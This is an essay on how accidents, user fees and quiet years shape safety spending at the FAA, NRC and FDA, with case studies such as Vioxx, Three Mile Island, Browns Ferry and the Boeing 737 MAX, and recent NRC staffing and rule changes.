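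The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget rose from about $470 million in fiscal 2000 to nearly $1.1 billion in 2010, partly for security after the September 11 attacks and partly to review applications for more than two dozen new reactors. The expected building boom never arrived, and companies eventually completed only two of those reactors. Between 2013 and 2022, 13 existing reactors closed. Owners complained that they were paying for an agency built for a much larger industry, and the agency's budget fell by about a fifth between 2014 and 2020.

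Some of that cut was reasonable, since reviewers hired for canceled reactors had less to do. But fee recovery gave the owners a direct financial interest in the size of the cut. Congress later saw the hourly charges as an obstacle to new plants. Since October 2025, developers of advanced reactors have paid less than half the normal rate, and taxpayers make up the difference.

### Paying the FDA for faster reviews

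Slow drug reviews, rather than a drug disaster, led to the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. AIDS patients were demanding faster access to treatments, and companies were losing sales while their applications waited. A drug that sells $500 million a year brings in about $40 million a month, so a company could pay a large fee and still make money if approval came a few weeks sooner.

Companies had opposed earlier fee proposals because the government might have kept the money and cut the FDA's ordinary funding. The 1992 law prevented this by letting the agency collect fees only if Congress maintained the FDA's regular funding, adjusted for inflation. In return, the FDA agreed that by 1997 it would decide on 90 percent of standard applications within 12 months and 90 percent of priority applications, those for drugs that looked like an important advance, within six months.

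At first, an application with clinical data cost $100,000. Companies also paid annual fees for their factories and for products already on sale. The law set a target for total fee income of $36 million in 1993, rising to $84 million in 1997.

The fees paid for faster drug reviews, which companies wanted. GAO reported in 2002 that the staff reviewing drugs had grown 77 percent, from about 1,300 to 2,300, and that the median approval time for standard drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) puts the current medians at 12 months for standard applications and eight for priority ones, and credits the fees for the improvement. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his colleagues found in 2003 that staff numbers mattered much more than where the money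 came from, so Congress could probably have achieved most of the same speed with tax funding, which it had not provided for decades.

### Vioxx and drugs already on sale

The 1992 law let the FDA spend fees only on reviewing applications. The fees did not cover watching for harm after approval, and companies had no commercial reason to want more of it. The funding condition made the imbalance worse, because the FDA had to keep up its own spending on reviews to collect the fees. When Congress didn't fully cover pay raises, the agency had to find savings in its other work.

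In 2002 Congress loosened the restriction slightly. Fees could now pay for monitoring a new drug for its first two years on sale, or three for a riskier one, but only if the company had applied for approval after the change took effect.

Vioxx was too old to qualify, since the FDA had approved it in May 1999 after a six-month priority review. By early 2000 Merck had results from a trial of about 8,000 patients in which those taking Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. The FDA had no power to order a new trial or dictate the warning on the label, so it negotiated the wording with Merck until April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's drug safety office, and his coauthors later estimated that Vioxx had caused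 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

In fiscal 2005 the FDA office that reviewed new drugs had about 715 staff and spent $111 million, according to GAO. The office that monitored drugs on sale had about 107 staff and spent $27 million. The Institute of Medicine's 2006 report, *The Future of Drug Safety*, describes this imbalance in resources and a similar one in authority. The safety office could only advise, while the officials who had approved a drug decided what to do if it later looked dangerous. The institute's committee wanted more money for monitoring safety after approval, preferably from general taxes because fees came with conditions.

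Congress gave the FDA more money but mostly kept the user fees. President Bush signed the renewal of the user-fee law on September 27, 2007, three days before it was due to expire. The renewal allowed the agency to spend fees on a drug's safety for as long as the drug was on sale, and added $225 million in fees for that purpose over five years. The FDA also gained the power to require studies and label changes after approval. Congress told it to build, by 2012, a system for finding side effects in the medical records of 100 million patients.

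More monitoring staff alone might not have helped much with Vioxx, since the FDA already knew about the trial results in 2000 and mainly lacked the power to act on them. The new legal powers were probably worth at least as much as the $225 million, and both were responses to an accident. Growth and delay had been enough to create the drug fee, but Congress did not fully extend it to the work that companies did not want to pay for until Vioxx.

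### Do deadlines make drugs less safe?

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn looked for signs that FDA reviewers were rushing in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). They found that the agency approved an unusual number of drugs just before their deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of getting the FDA's strongest warning, compared with drugs approved at other times.

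These estimates are very uncertain because few drugs are withdrawn. The 95 percent range for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff led by the economist Clark Nardinelli replied that some of the approval dates and classifications were wrong, and that they found no statistically significant effect using the agency's own records. Carpenter and his coauthors corrected their data and said the pattern remained.

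In the 2008 data, drugs approved after the deadline had fewer problems than those approved just before it. If the explanation were only that difficult drugs take longer to review, the later approvals should have had at least as many problems. It is therefore plausible that rushing caused some harm, though a handful of drugs can change the result.

Withdrawal rates give little evidence that fees made new drugs much more dangerous. GAO found that safety problems led companies to withdraw 3.1 percent of the drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 and 3.5 percent of those approved from 1993 to 2000. In a 2008 study, the economist Tomas Philipson and his colleagues estimated that faster access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn caused the loss of at most 56,000. That comparison leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market, but the gap is wide enough that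 the faster reviews were probably worth it.

### Steady money and dependence on the industry

The three systems respond differently when an industry doubles in size:

| Fee | What determines total income | If the industry doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation taxes | tax rates, fares and traffic | income roughly doubles if fares hold, but Congress decides how much to spend |
| Nuclear license fees | the NRC's budget | no automatic increase, and each reactor's annual fee falls |
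| Drug fees | a five-year agreement, adjusted for inflation and workload | income rises if the review workload does |

Drug fees come closest to tying safety spending to industry growth, though they depend more on the number of applications and products than on the number of patients. The FDA works out how much money it needs before setting the rates. According to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, it bases them on its resources and the number of applications it expects, so a year with fewer applications can bring a higher fee for each. Since fiscal 2018, about 80 percent of fee income has come from annual fees on approved products, which are steadier than application fees.

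In fiscal 2026 the FDA charged about $4.7 million to review a drug application with clinical data, and companies paid about $442,000 a year for each approved product. The application fee was roughly 20 times the 1993 fee, after adjusting for inflation, but still a tiny part of the cost of developing a drug. Fees of all kinds now fund about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs.

Critics worry that the FDA will go easy on the companies that pay it. A single company has little leverage, since it pays the application fee up front and can't get a refund if it dislikes the decision. The industry as a whole has more, because every five years it negotiates with the agency over what the fees will fund. Since 2007 the FDA has had to consult patient groups and publish minutes of the talks, but companies still have more at stake in review times than in most of the agency's other work.

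The main danger is therefore that work the fees don't cover will be neglected. General taxes could pay for that work, but the 1990s suggest that Congress doesn't reliably fund it. Even so, without fees the FDA would probably have had slower reviews and no better monitoring. A fee that covers a product's whole life, as the drug fee has since 2007, keeps most of the benefit.

The current drug-fee law expires on September 30, 2027. The FDA and the industry have negotiated a renewal for fiscal 2028 to 2032. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, calls it the first such deal in thirty years to cost less and call for less hiring. The deal follows staff cuts at the agency that began in 2025. RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup* reports that a senior official doesn't think the 2026 elections will prevent renewal, but Congress could still miss the deadline.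 It passed the previous renewal on September 30, 2022, the day the old law expired.

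## Why some accidents raise spending and others do not

The Vioxx withdrawal led Congress to give the FDA more money and new powers. But after the 1949 collision near Washington National Airport, spending on the airways fell two years in a row. Political scientists explain such differences with a theory of focusing events, meaning sudden disasters that draw attention to a problem. The theory is mostly about laws, so it takes some adapting to explain budgets.

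### Problems, proposals and politics

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transportation policy in Washington. He came to see policy making as three mostly separate streams: problems that worry people, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. A law can pass when somebody brings all three together, but the opportunity usually doesn't last long.

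An accident can create the opportunity by making a problem urgent, but Kingdon thought the accident had to be combined with something else, such as an existing proposal or a second accident soon afterward. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, notes that Kingdon's interviewees mentioned aviation accidents only in 1979, after a collision over San Diego and a DC-10 crash in Chicago eight months later.

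Thomas Birkland, a political scientist at North Carolina State University, has done the most to test the idea. In *After Disaster* (1997), he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The Exxon Valdez tanker spill of 1989 killed no one, but pictures of oiled birds and otters ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill law. He found that Three Mile Island had less concrete results, because its harm was invisible and the two sides on nuclear power already held fixed positions. The industry presented the accident as a success for its backup systems.

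That verdict seems odd given how much the retrofits cost, but Birkland was studying Congress, and the NRC could already order owners to change their plants without a new law. Counting only laws therefore misses one of the largest increases in safety spending prompted by an accident in any of the three industries.

In his 2006 book *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland lists conditions that help turn a disaster into policy: media attention, concern among a large part of the public, organized advocates, and existing ideas. He had assumed that a disaster also reveals its causes and so narrows the debate. By 2019 he thought this was at best incomplete. The hijackers of September 11, 2001 got weapons past airport checkpoints and entered cockpits through doors that didn't lock. Congress dealt with both weaknesses, but advocates also used the attacks to revive a much wider range of security proposals,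 most of them years old.

The 1996 explosion of the TWA jumbo jet is a clearer case of spending that didn't address the cause. Engineers already knew that vapor in a nearly empty fuel tank could explode, and Boeing had considered a system to fill the 747's tanks with inert gas when designing the plane. Congress paid for bomb detectors within months of the accident, but the FAA didn't require airlines to make fuel tanks less flammable until 2008.

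### Oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises

*Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) collects ten case studies of how rich democracies responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. Some governments tightened standards, reorganized agencies or made companies disclose more. Others made cosmetic changes that hid how little they were doing.

In a conference talk, *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, the Duke University historian Edward Balleisen described what separates accidents that raise spending from those that do not (Balleisen, 2014). His list begins with how much a government has already invested in reforms that somebody blocked. It also includes the severity of the harm, obvious villains and victims, a persuasive story about what went wrong, repeated crises, and proximity, meaning whether people think the same thing could happen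 to them. Proximity depends on technology as well as distance, which fits the weak American response to Chernobyl.

Balleisen adds that the process often takes a decade or more, because it takes time to work out what happened and what to do about it. Spending on the retrofits after Three Mile Island also came slowly.

### A checklist

These lists reduce to four conditions: people can see the victims, the cause is clear, somebody has already drafted a remedy, and an organized advocate is pushing for it. Spending also requires an agency that can pay for the remedy or make others pay. Birkland's work on school shootings suggests why. Americans blamed guns, video games, parents and much else, but Congress mostly toughened penalties and funded school security, because those measures were within its power.

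| Accident | Visible victims | Clear cause | Remedy drafted | Advocate | Able agency | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfanilamide, 1937 | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes | Congress required proof of safety in 1938. |
| Washington National, 1949 | yes | yes | yes | partly | no | Airway spending fell for two years. |
| Grand Canyon, 1956 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | Congress added $45 million in a month. |
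| New York collision, 1960 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | Airway spending fell 1 percent. |
| Thalidomide, 1961 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | Congress required proof that drugs work. |
| San Diego, 1978 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | The FAA ordered no collision-avoidance device. |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | no | yes | partly | yes | yes | Owners paid for years of retrofits. |
| Cerritos, 1986 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | Congress required collision avoidance in 1987. |
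| Vioxx, 2004 | partly | yes | partly | yes | yes | Congress added $225 million in fees in 2007. |

The checklist works fairly well for aircraft. The 1978 San Diego collision killed more people than the Cerritos collision, but the FAA had not yet settled on a device it could order airlines to buy. In 1949 the government had a plan for radar, but it then spent the money on the Korean War.

Two accidents in the table don't fit the pattern. The New York collision met every condition but didn't raise spending, probably because Congress had already quadrupled airway spending since 1956. Three Mile Island had no visible victims and few ready remedies, but it still led to enormous spending. The NRC could make utilities pay without asking Congress for money, so it needed less public anger to act.

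A more serious problem with any table like this one is hindsight. Birkland concedes that nobody can tell how much an accident focused attention until its effects are known. Someone who knows that a law passed can easily find a clear cause and a strong advocate in the events before it. A real test would have to score the conditions before looking at the spending.

### Accidents that changed little

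The fire started by a candle at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in March 1975 nearly became a disaster. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #98*, the fire disabled all of the emergency core cooling systems for one reactor and most of those for a second. Workers improvised other ways to pump in water and kept both cores covered.

The remedy after the 1975 Browns Ferry fire was mostly to keep the cables for a safety system away from the cables for its backup. The government had published guidance on separating them in February 1974, a year before the fire. The NRC's *Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) dates the first recommendations to February 1976 and the binding rule to November 1980. Three Mile Island had melted down by then, so it is hard to know how much the fire contributed to the rule.

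The rule required owners either to put 20 feet between the two sets of cables, with sprinklers and detectors, or to protect one set with a barrier that could withstand fire for one to three hours. Many older plants had no room for this. By 2001 the NRC had granted more than 900 exemptions, or about nine per operating reactor, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2008). Often the owner promised that a worker would turn a valve by hand. One plant posted fire watches for more than five years instead of replacing faulty seals. In January 2008 the NRC's inspector general reported that nobody had done the tests needed to approve one important type of fireproof wrap.

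It is therefore too strong to say that the Browns Ferry fire changed little. The plants in the Oak Ridge study spent heavily on fire protection, and *Insights From 44 Years Of NRC Fire Protection Inspections* (Boulden, 2024) reports that governments around the world have used the American rule as a model. GAO also found that none of the 125 fires reported between 1995 and 2007 had threatened a plant's ability to shut down safely. But a near miss this serious took almost six years to produce a rule, and plant owners were still working around it three decades later.

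The partial meltdown at the Fermi reactor near Detroit in October 1966 had even less effect. The AEC had allowed the reactor to be built ten years earlier, although its own safety advisers had reservations. A loose metal plate blocked the coolant, and parts of two fuel assemblies melted. Fermi was an experimental breeder, so utilities saw little connection between it and the reactors they were buying, and their orders rose the next year.

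The Concorde is a similar case in aviation. In June 1979 two tires burst on an Air France Concorde taking off from Washington's Dulles airport. Debris damaged an engine, punctured fuel tanks and cut hydraulic lines, but the crew landed safely. Air France had three more tire failures on takeoff by early 1981, and American investigators wrote to the French authorities about the danger. Regulators ordered better tire inspections and a device to warn of low pressure, but not stronger fuel tanks.

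In 1993 a broken water deflector, a part that keeps spray from the wheels out of the engines, punctured a fuel tank on a British Airways Concorde. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) reports that British Airways recommended changes to the deflector in 1995, but that Air France had not made them by 2000. In July 2000 an Air France Concorde ran over a strip of metal in Paris. A tire burst, a piece of it hit the wing, and fuel poured out and caught fire. The crash killed 113 people. Investigators then counted 57 earlier tire failures on Concordes, six of which had punctured tanks.

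The deflector change would probably not have prevented the 2000 Concorde crash, because a piece of tire did the damage. Tank liners and tougher tires might have, and the airlines installed both afterward. British Airways spent about £17 million on the safety work, which is a lot for a fleet of seven aircraft. No passenger had died on a Concorde before the crash.

In the drug industry, an accident can kill people for years and still change little. Parke-Davis began selling the antibiotic chloramphenicol in 1949. By 1952 doctors had linked it to aplastic anemia, a disease, usually fatal at the time, in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells. The FDA consulted outside experts, left the drug on the market and required a warning. The American Medical Association set up a registry of cases. Sales dropped and then recovered.

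By the 1960s doctors were giving chloramphenicol to nearly four million Americans a year, often for minor infections. A California study later put the risk of aplastic anemia from the drug at roughly one in 30,000, which implies more than 100 cases a year. Sales fell for good only after Senate hearings in 1967 and 1968. The cause of the anemia was known, and prescribing something else was a cheap remedy. But the victims were scattered, and the FDA had no power over what doctors prescribed.

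### Did the 1937 poisonings cause the 1938 act?

In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Carpenter and Sin (2007) examine the usual story about the sulfanilamide deaths, in which a tragedy angers the public and politicians respond with a law. This story is the main rival to the theory that industries get regulation passed for their own benefit. Carpenter and Sin write that scholars repeat it so often that it "remains virtually unexamined in empirical and historical analyses." We can't tell just from a law following a tragedy whether the tragedy led to it, or how.

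The campaign for a new food and drug law certainly began before the poisonings. A Senate subcommittee held hearings on a bill in December 1933, almost four years earlier, and Congress held three more rounds by August 1935. Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary*, describes the FDA's "Chamber of Horrors", an exhibit of harmful products that it couldn't ban, and the women's organizations that lobbied for the bill. Ballentine writes that the two sides had resolved most of their arguments by 1937. They still disagreed over which agency should police advertising, and Congress settled that in March 1938 by giving the job to the Federal Trade Commission. This cleared the way for the bill regardless of the poisonings.

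The public did not follow the bill closely either. The New York Times seems to have put it on the front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. If outrage over the deaths moved Congress, it probably did so through officials and organized groups. The secretary of agriculture's report presented the deaths as a preventable tragedy that called for a new law. According to *Drugs that will take little lives*, an article from MDDUS, a British organization that insures doctors, Congress redrafted the stalled bill based on that report.

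The redrafting matters most for spending. The FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's official history, lists the main changes the agency sought from 1933: food standards, a ban on false cures, power over cosmetics and medical devices, clearer inspection rights and control of advertising. The list does not include proof of safety before sale. The same history credits the outcry over the deaths with both reshaping the drug provisions and pushing the bill through.

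Without the poisonings, Congress might well have passed a food and drug law within a year or two, since the campaign had already led to a bill. But that law would probably have cost drug companies less, because the deaths explain the clause that made companies pay for safety tests better than the campaign does.

### Accidents missing from the histories

Most evidence that accidents raise spending comes from histories of laws, whose writers start with a law and look back for its cause. According to *Air Law*, a law review comment on the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, it took "several major air tragedies" to awaken Congress. The comment leaves out the budget increase that Congress voted before the Grand Canyon collision.

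*Policy Shock* has the same bias, as its concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (2017), acknowledges. The editors chose crises that had typically led to some change because they wanted to study how regulation changes, not whether it does. The chapter cites mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as crises that may have changed little in American regulation, and the 1990 program to reduce acid rain as a reform with no crisis before it.

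Studying only the famous jumps in safety spending can make accidents seem to matter more than they do. Suppose an industry has 60 years of records. Serious accidents happened in 20 of those years, and safety spending jumped after eight of them, or 40 percent. Spending also jumped in 12 of the 40 years without an accident, or 30 percent. An accident raised the chance of a jump by only ten percentage points, but a historian who studied only the eight famous jumps would find that each followed an accident.

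Whether a law counts as a response to an accident also depends on how many years historians allow between the two. If serious accidents happen at random, once every three years on average, a law passed on any date has a 49 percent chance of falling within two years after an accident and a 96 percent chance of falling within ten. A ten-year window will therefore make almost any law look like a response to an accident. But a two-year window, which Birkland's early work used, would miss most of the spending after Three Mile Island.

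A fair sample would start with a list of accidents and near misses chosen for how dangerous they were, not how famous they became, and some industries have such lists. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, and the NRC ranks reactor events by how close they came to damaging the core. Browns Ferry ranks second on the NRC's list, after Three Mile Island. Third is a little-known event at the Rancho Seco plant in California in March 1978, when a worker dropped a light bulb into a control panel and the short circuit knocked out many of the instruments that the operators relied on.

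Researchers would then score each event on the five conditions before looking up what happened to spending, and then compare any change in spending with the existing trend. They would also need to look at years without accidents, to see how often spending rises anyway. Nobody seems to have done this for all three industries. Drugs would be the hardest to study, because any list of events would leave out harms that no doctor noticed.

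### What airlines learn from near misses

Studies of near misses avoid part of this problem because they can include every reported event at every company. Haunschild and Sullivan studied accidents and incidents at U.S. airlines from 1983 to 1997. An incident is an event short of an accident that affects safety or could affect it. The nine largest airlines each averaged about three accidents and 18 serious incidents a year, so incidents gave them about six times as many chances to learn as accidents did.

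Airlines that had more accidents and incidents in the past tended to have slightly fewer later on, but the variety of causes mattered much more than the number of past events. The average rate was about four events per 100,000 departures. The rate was about 1.7 lower for an airline whose past events had unusually varied causes (one standard deviation above the average).

Haunschild and Sullivan think that airlines find it harder to blame the pilot and stop there when their accidents have varied causes. One airline had two accidents, the first after a pilot took off without de-icing and the second after mechanics forgot to replace engine covers. Managers who compared the two realized that everyone had been rushing to leave on time. It was mainly airlines with few types of aircraft that learned this way. Airlines with more varied fleets seemed to learn from other companies instead.

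The study measures accident rates, not spending, so it can't show whether the airlines paid for the improvement. Telling mechanics to slow down makes some departures late, and the cost of those delays doesn't appear in a safety budget.

People also learn little from near misses they don't recognize as dangerous. Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they improved after accidents and obviously dangerous near misses, but not after near misses without a clear warning of danger. The thousands of close encounters near Washington National before the 2025 collision look like the second kind, since both aircraft landed normally each time.

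In *Learning from Incidents*, Cooke (2003) argues that many disasters happened because organizations ignored earlier warning signs. This is probably true, but the argument has the same weakness as the histories of laws. An investigator who searches an airline's files after a crash will nearly always find a warning, but rarely asks how many similar warnings were not followed by a crash. A company that spent money on every such warning would waste some of it.

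Sharing warnings is cheaper, but aviation set up a system for it only after a crash. In the fall of 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport misunderstood an instruction from controllers and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain. That crash led the FAA to order ground-proximity warnings. In 1976 the FAA and NASA opened a confidential system through which pilots at any airline could report near misses.

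## What happens to safety effort in quiet years

After a few years without a serious accident, safety effort often shrinks. The people who set budgets turn to other problems, and each cut seems harmless because nothing goes wrong afterward. The dangerous cuts are harder to spot because some cuts are harmless.

In *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) described how the public loses interest in a problem. Experts worry about it for years before anyone else notices. Then a dramatic event alarms people, who assume somebody can fix the problem quickly. Their enthusiasm fades as they learn what the fix would cost and who would have to give something up. They get discouraged or bored, and a newer problem takes over the news.

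Downs thought the agencies and programs that governments create during a period of public alarm nearly always outlive it, though often with less money than the problem needs. The FDA's budget followed roughly this course after thalidomide. Its growth slowed after two years, but the agency kept what it had gained.

A company that cuts safety spending is certain to save money, but it can't see the accidents the spending was preventing. Suppose a company expects one serious accident every 20 years, and a cut in maintenance doubles the expected rate to one every 10 years. The company still has a 61 percent chance of getting through the next five years without an accident, compared with 78 percent before the cut. Most managers who make such a cut can therefore report five years later that it did no harm.

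*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) explains how risk can rise without anyone deciding to take more of it. People have some freedom in how they do their jobs. Managers push them toward cheaper methods, and they look for easier ones themselves, so their habits drift toward the point where the work stops being safe. A safety campaign pushes against this drift only while someone keeps it up.

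Backup systems make the drift harder to notice. Suppose a plant has three independent protections, each of which fails one time in 100, so all three fail together one time in a million. If workers let one protection lapse, the danger rises a hundredfold, but the plant runs as before. One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Different departments had allowed too many passengers, changed the docking procedure and put the crew under time pressure. None of them could easily see how their decisions combined.

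Rasmussen drew this pattern from inquiries into disasters, so he had no comparable record of companies that drifted just as far without a disaster. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation, but a simulation of his theory can't show how common the drift is in real companies.

The corroded reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio fits his description well. In late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order for the plant to shut down by the end of the year and be checked for cracks. The owner wanted to wait until the next refueling, and the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February. By then leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, and only a thin stainless steel lining was holding in the pressure. The owner had left acid deposits on the lid through several earlier refuelings. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern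 about the owner's costs had strongly influenced the delay.

### When spending less makes sense

Rules can also stay in force after the reason for them has gone. From 1953 American rules kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport because piston engines failed fairly often, but jet engines proved much more reliable. In 1985 the FAA began letting some twin-engine jets fly up to two hours from an airport, and later three. Airlines could then use them on ocean routes in place of three- and four-engine aircraft, which burned more fuel. Engine failures haven't caused the crashes that critics feared.

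The FAA relaxed that rule in steps, and only for aircraft whose engines had a good enough record. It is hard to tell an efficient cut from a careless one by looking at a budget, but it helps to ask whether anyone first checked that the danger had fallen or that the rule had no effect.

Even Rasmussen thought that working close to a known limit might be safer than requiring an excessive margin, because people under pressure will reduce the margin in unpredictable ways. He wanted companies to identify the limits and make them visible to the people doing the work.

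### The Boeing 737 MAX

No passenger died in an accident on a scheduled American airline between February 2009 and April 2018. During those years Boeing designed the 737 MAX, and the FAA certified it.

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every design, so for decades it has authorized some of a manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. This saves money, and Boeing's engineers know their aircraft better than outsiders do. But from 2009 Boeing selected and managed these employees itself. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 people working in this system at Boeing.

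Delegation also grew during the project. The FAA initially gave Boeing responsibility for 28 of the 87 plans for showing that the MAX met the rules. By November 2016, Boeing had responsibility for 79 of 91. Congress later told the FAA to delegate even more, in a law that President Trump signed on October 5, 2018, which was 24 days before the first MAX crash.

Boeing was in a hurry because Airbus had announced a more fuel-efficient A320 in December 2010. The following July, American Airlines, which had been buying only from Boeing, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing gave up the idea of building an all-new aircraft and put bigger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. It promised airlines that their 737 pilots wouldn't need simulator training for the new version. If they did need it, Boeing would owe Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft.

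The new engines sat farther forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep maneuvers. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. During development Boeing made the software about four times as powerful, but some of the FAA officials who needed to know didn't learn of the change. Boeing also got the FAA's agreement to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize a malfunction and respond within seconds.

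On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX flying from Jakarta, and all 189 people aboard died. FAA analysts then estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157. The United States grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

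People still disagree about how far delegation was to blame. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary found in January 2020 that the certification system was basically sound. That September, the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee blamed excessive delegation, among other failures at Boeing and the FAA. Missing information was probably a bigger problem than delegation, since FAA engineers working from the same incomplete documents might also have approved MCAS. But an office of 45 people had little chance of discovering what Boeing had left out.

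### What the crashes cost Boeing and changed at the FAA

By early 2021 the crashes and the grounding had cost Boeing more than $20 billion in compensation, extra production costs and legal settlements. That was nearly a thousand times the average loss Chalk found for aircraft makers after earlier crashes, although inflation accounts for some of the difference. Making MCAS compare both sensors would have cost very little by comparison. Boeing had a strong financial reason to prevent the crashes, but its managers didn't act on it because they underestimated the danger.

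Congress tightened certification in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the people Boeing chooses to act on the agency's behalf, and manufacturers must disclose systems like MCAS. The law also penalizes supervisors who interfere with employees doing the FAA's work.

Some of the pressure soon returned. The law required modern crew alerts on any airliner the FAA certified after December 2022, and two MAX versions were still awaiting certification. Congress lifted the deadline that month and in exchange required Boeing to add other safety features across the MAX fleet. Supporters argued that pilots who switch between versions are safer when the cockpits are similar, while some victims' families saw the change as a favor to Boeing.

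On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not put back four bolts. Nobody died. The FAA's head admitted that its oversight had been too hands-off. The agency sent more inspectors into Boeing's factories and limited MAX production to 38 a month. In the fall of 2025 it raised the limit to 42 and let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for new aircraft. That November a judge dismissed the criminal case against Boeing over the 2018 and 2019 MAX crashes, under a deal in which the company agreed to spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality programs.

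### Nuclear regulation since May 2025

Cuts since 2025 test whether regulators can do more with fewer resources, although most of the cuts came from a drive to shrink the government, not from new evidence about safety. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) reports that staff numbers fell at every major federal agency in 2025, and at most of them by more than 10 percent.

President Trump also wanted faster decisions on reactors. On May 23, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14300, which requires the NRC to overhaul its rules and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The order aims to expand American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. Much of the new demand for power comes from data centers. The owner of Three Mile Island Unit 1, the twin of the reactor that melted, is preparing to restart it, and Microsoft has agreed to buy its power. The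 NRC also had data centers in mind when it proposed faster microreactor licensing in April 2026, according to *NRC proposed rule aims for speedier microreactor licensing* (Acharya, 2026).

The NRC grew slowly from 2,686 employees in January 2022 to 2,885 on January 19, 2025, according to *August Senate EPW Request*, the agency's answers to a Senate committee. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that it had since lost 510 people and hired 59, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). That is a net loss of about 16 percent.

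A shortage of money doesn't seem to explain the loss of staff. For fiscal 2026 the NRC (2025) requested $971.5 million, 2.9 percent more than the year before, and positions for 2,792 full-time staff. GAO found in September 2026 that most of those leaving had retired voluntarily. Congress had given the agency new powers in 2024 to hire people directly and pay them more, but two years later it had used neither and had only paid $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 employees.

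Supporters of the changes say the NRC used to take too long and ask for too much. Its staff finished the safety review of a TerraPower reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months, instead of the planned 27. Graham (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*, quotes an NRC technology official to support the view that each review now needs less work. If so, a smaller staff might do the same job.

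Some of the rule changes also seem to remove duplicated work without lowering the standard. Under a rule from October 2026, companies can reuse test data from reactors that the Energy Department or the military has authorized. They must still meet the NRC's requirements and explain how their commercial reactor differs from the tested one, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test Data* (2026).

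Other changes are harder to judge. In November 2026 the NRC narrowed the work of its independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose reservations about the Fermi reactor the AEC had overruled in 1956. The committee will concentrate on new designs and important safety issues. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman supports the change. The risk is that somebody has to decide in advance which issues are important, and that can be hard to tell. In the 1960s an increase in reactor size alone turned out to matter a great deal.

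The most disputed proposal would end the requirement that plants keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even when they are already below the legal limits. The NRC proposed this in July 2026 and would keep the limits themselves, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). Supporters say that plants spend heavily to avoid tiny doses with no measurable effect on health. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, calls the requirement a foundational principle that has minimized exposure for 50 years. In Rasmussen's terms, the requirement is a constant push away from the limit, so doses would probably rise somewhat without it, though how much harm that would do is uncertain.

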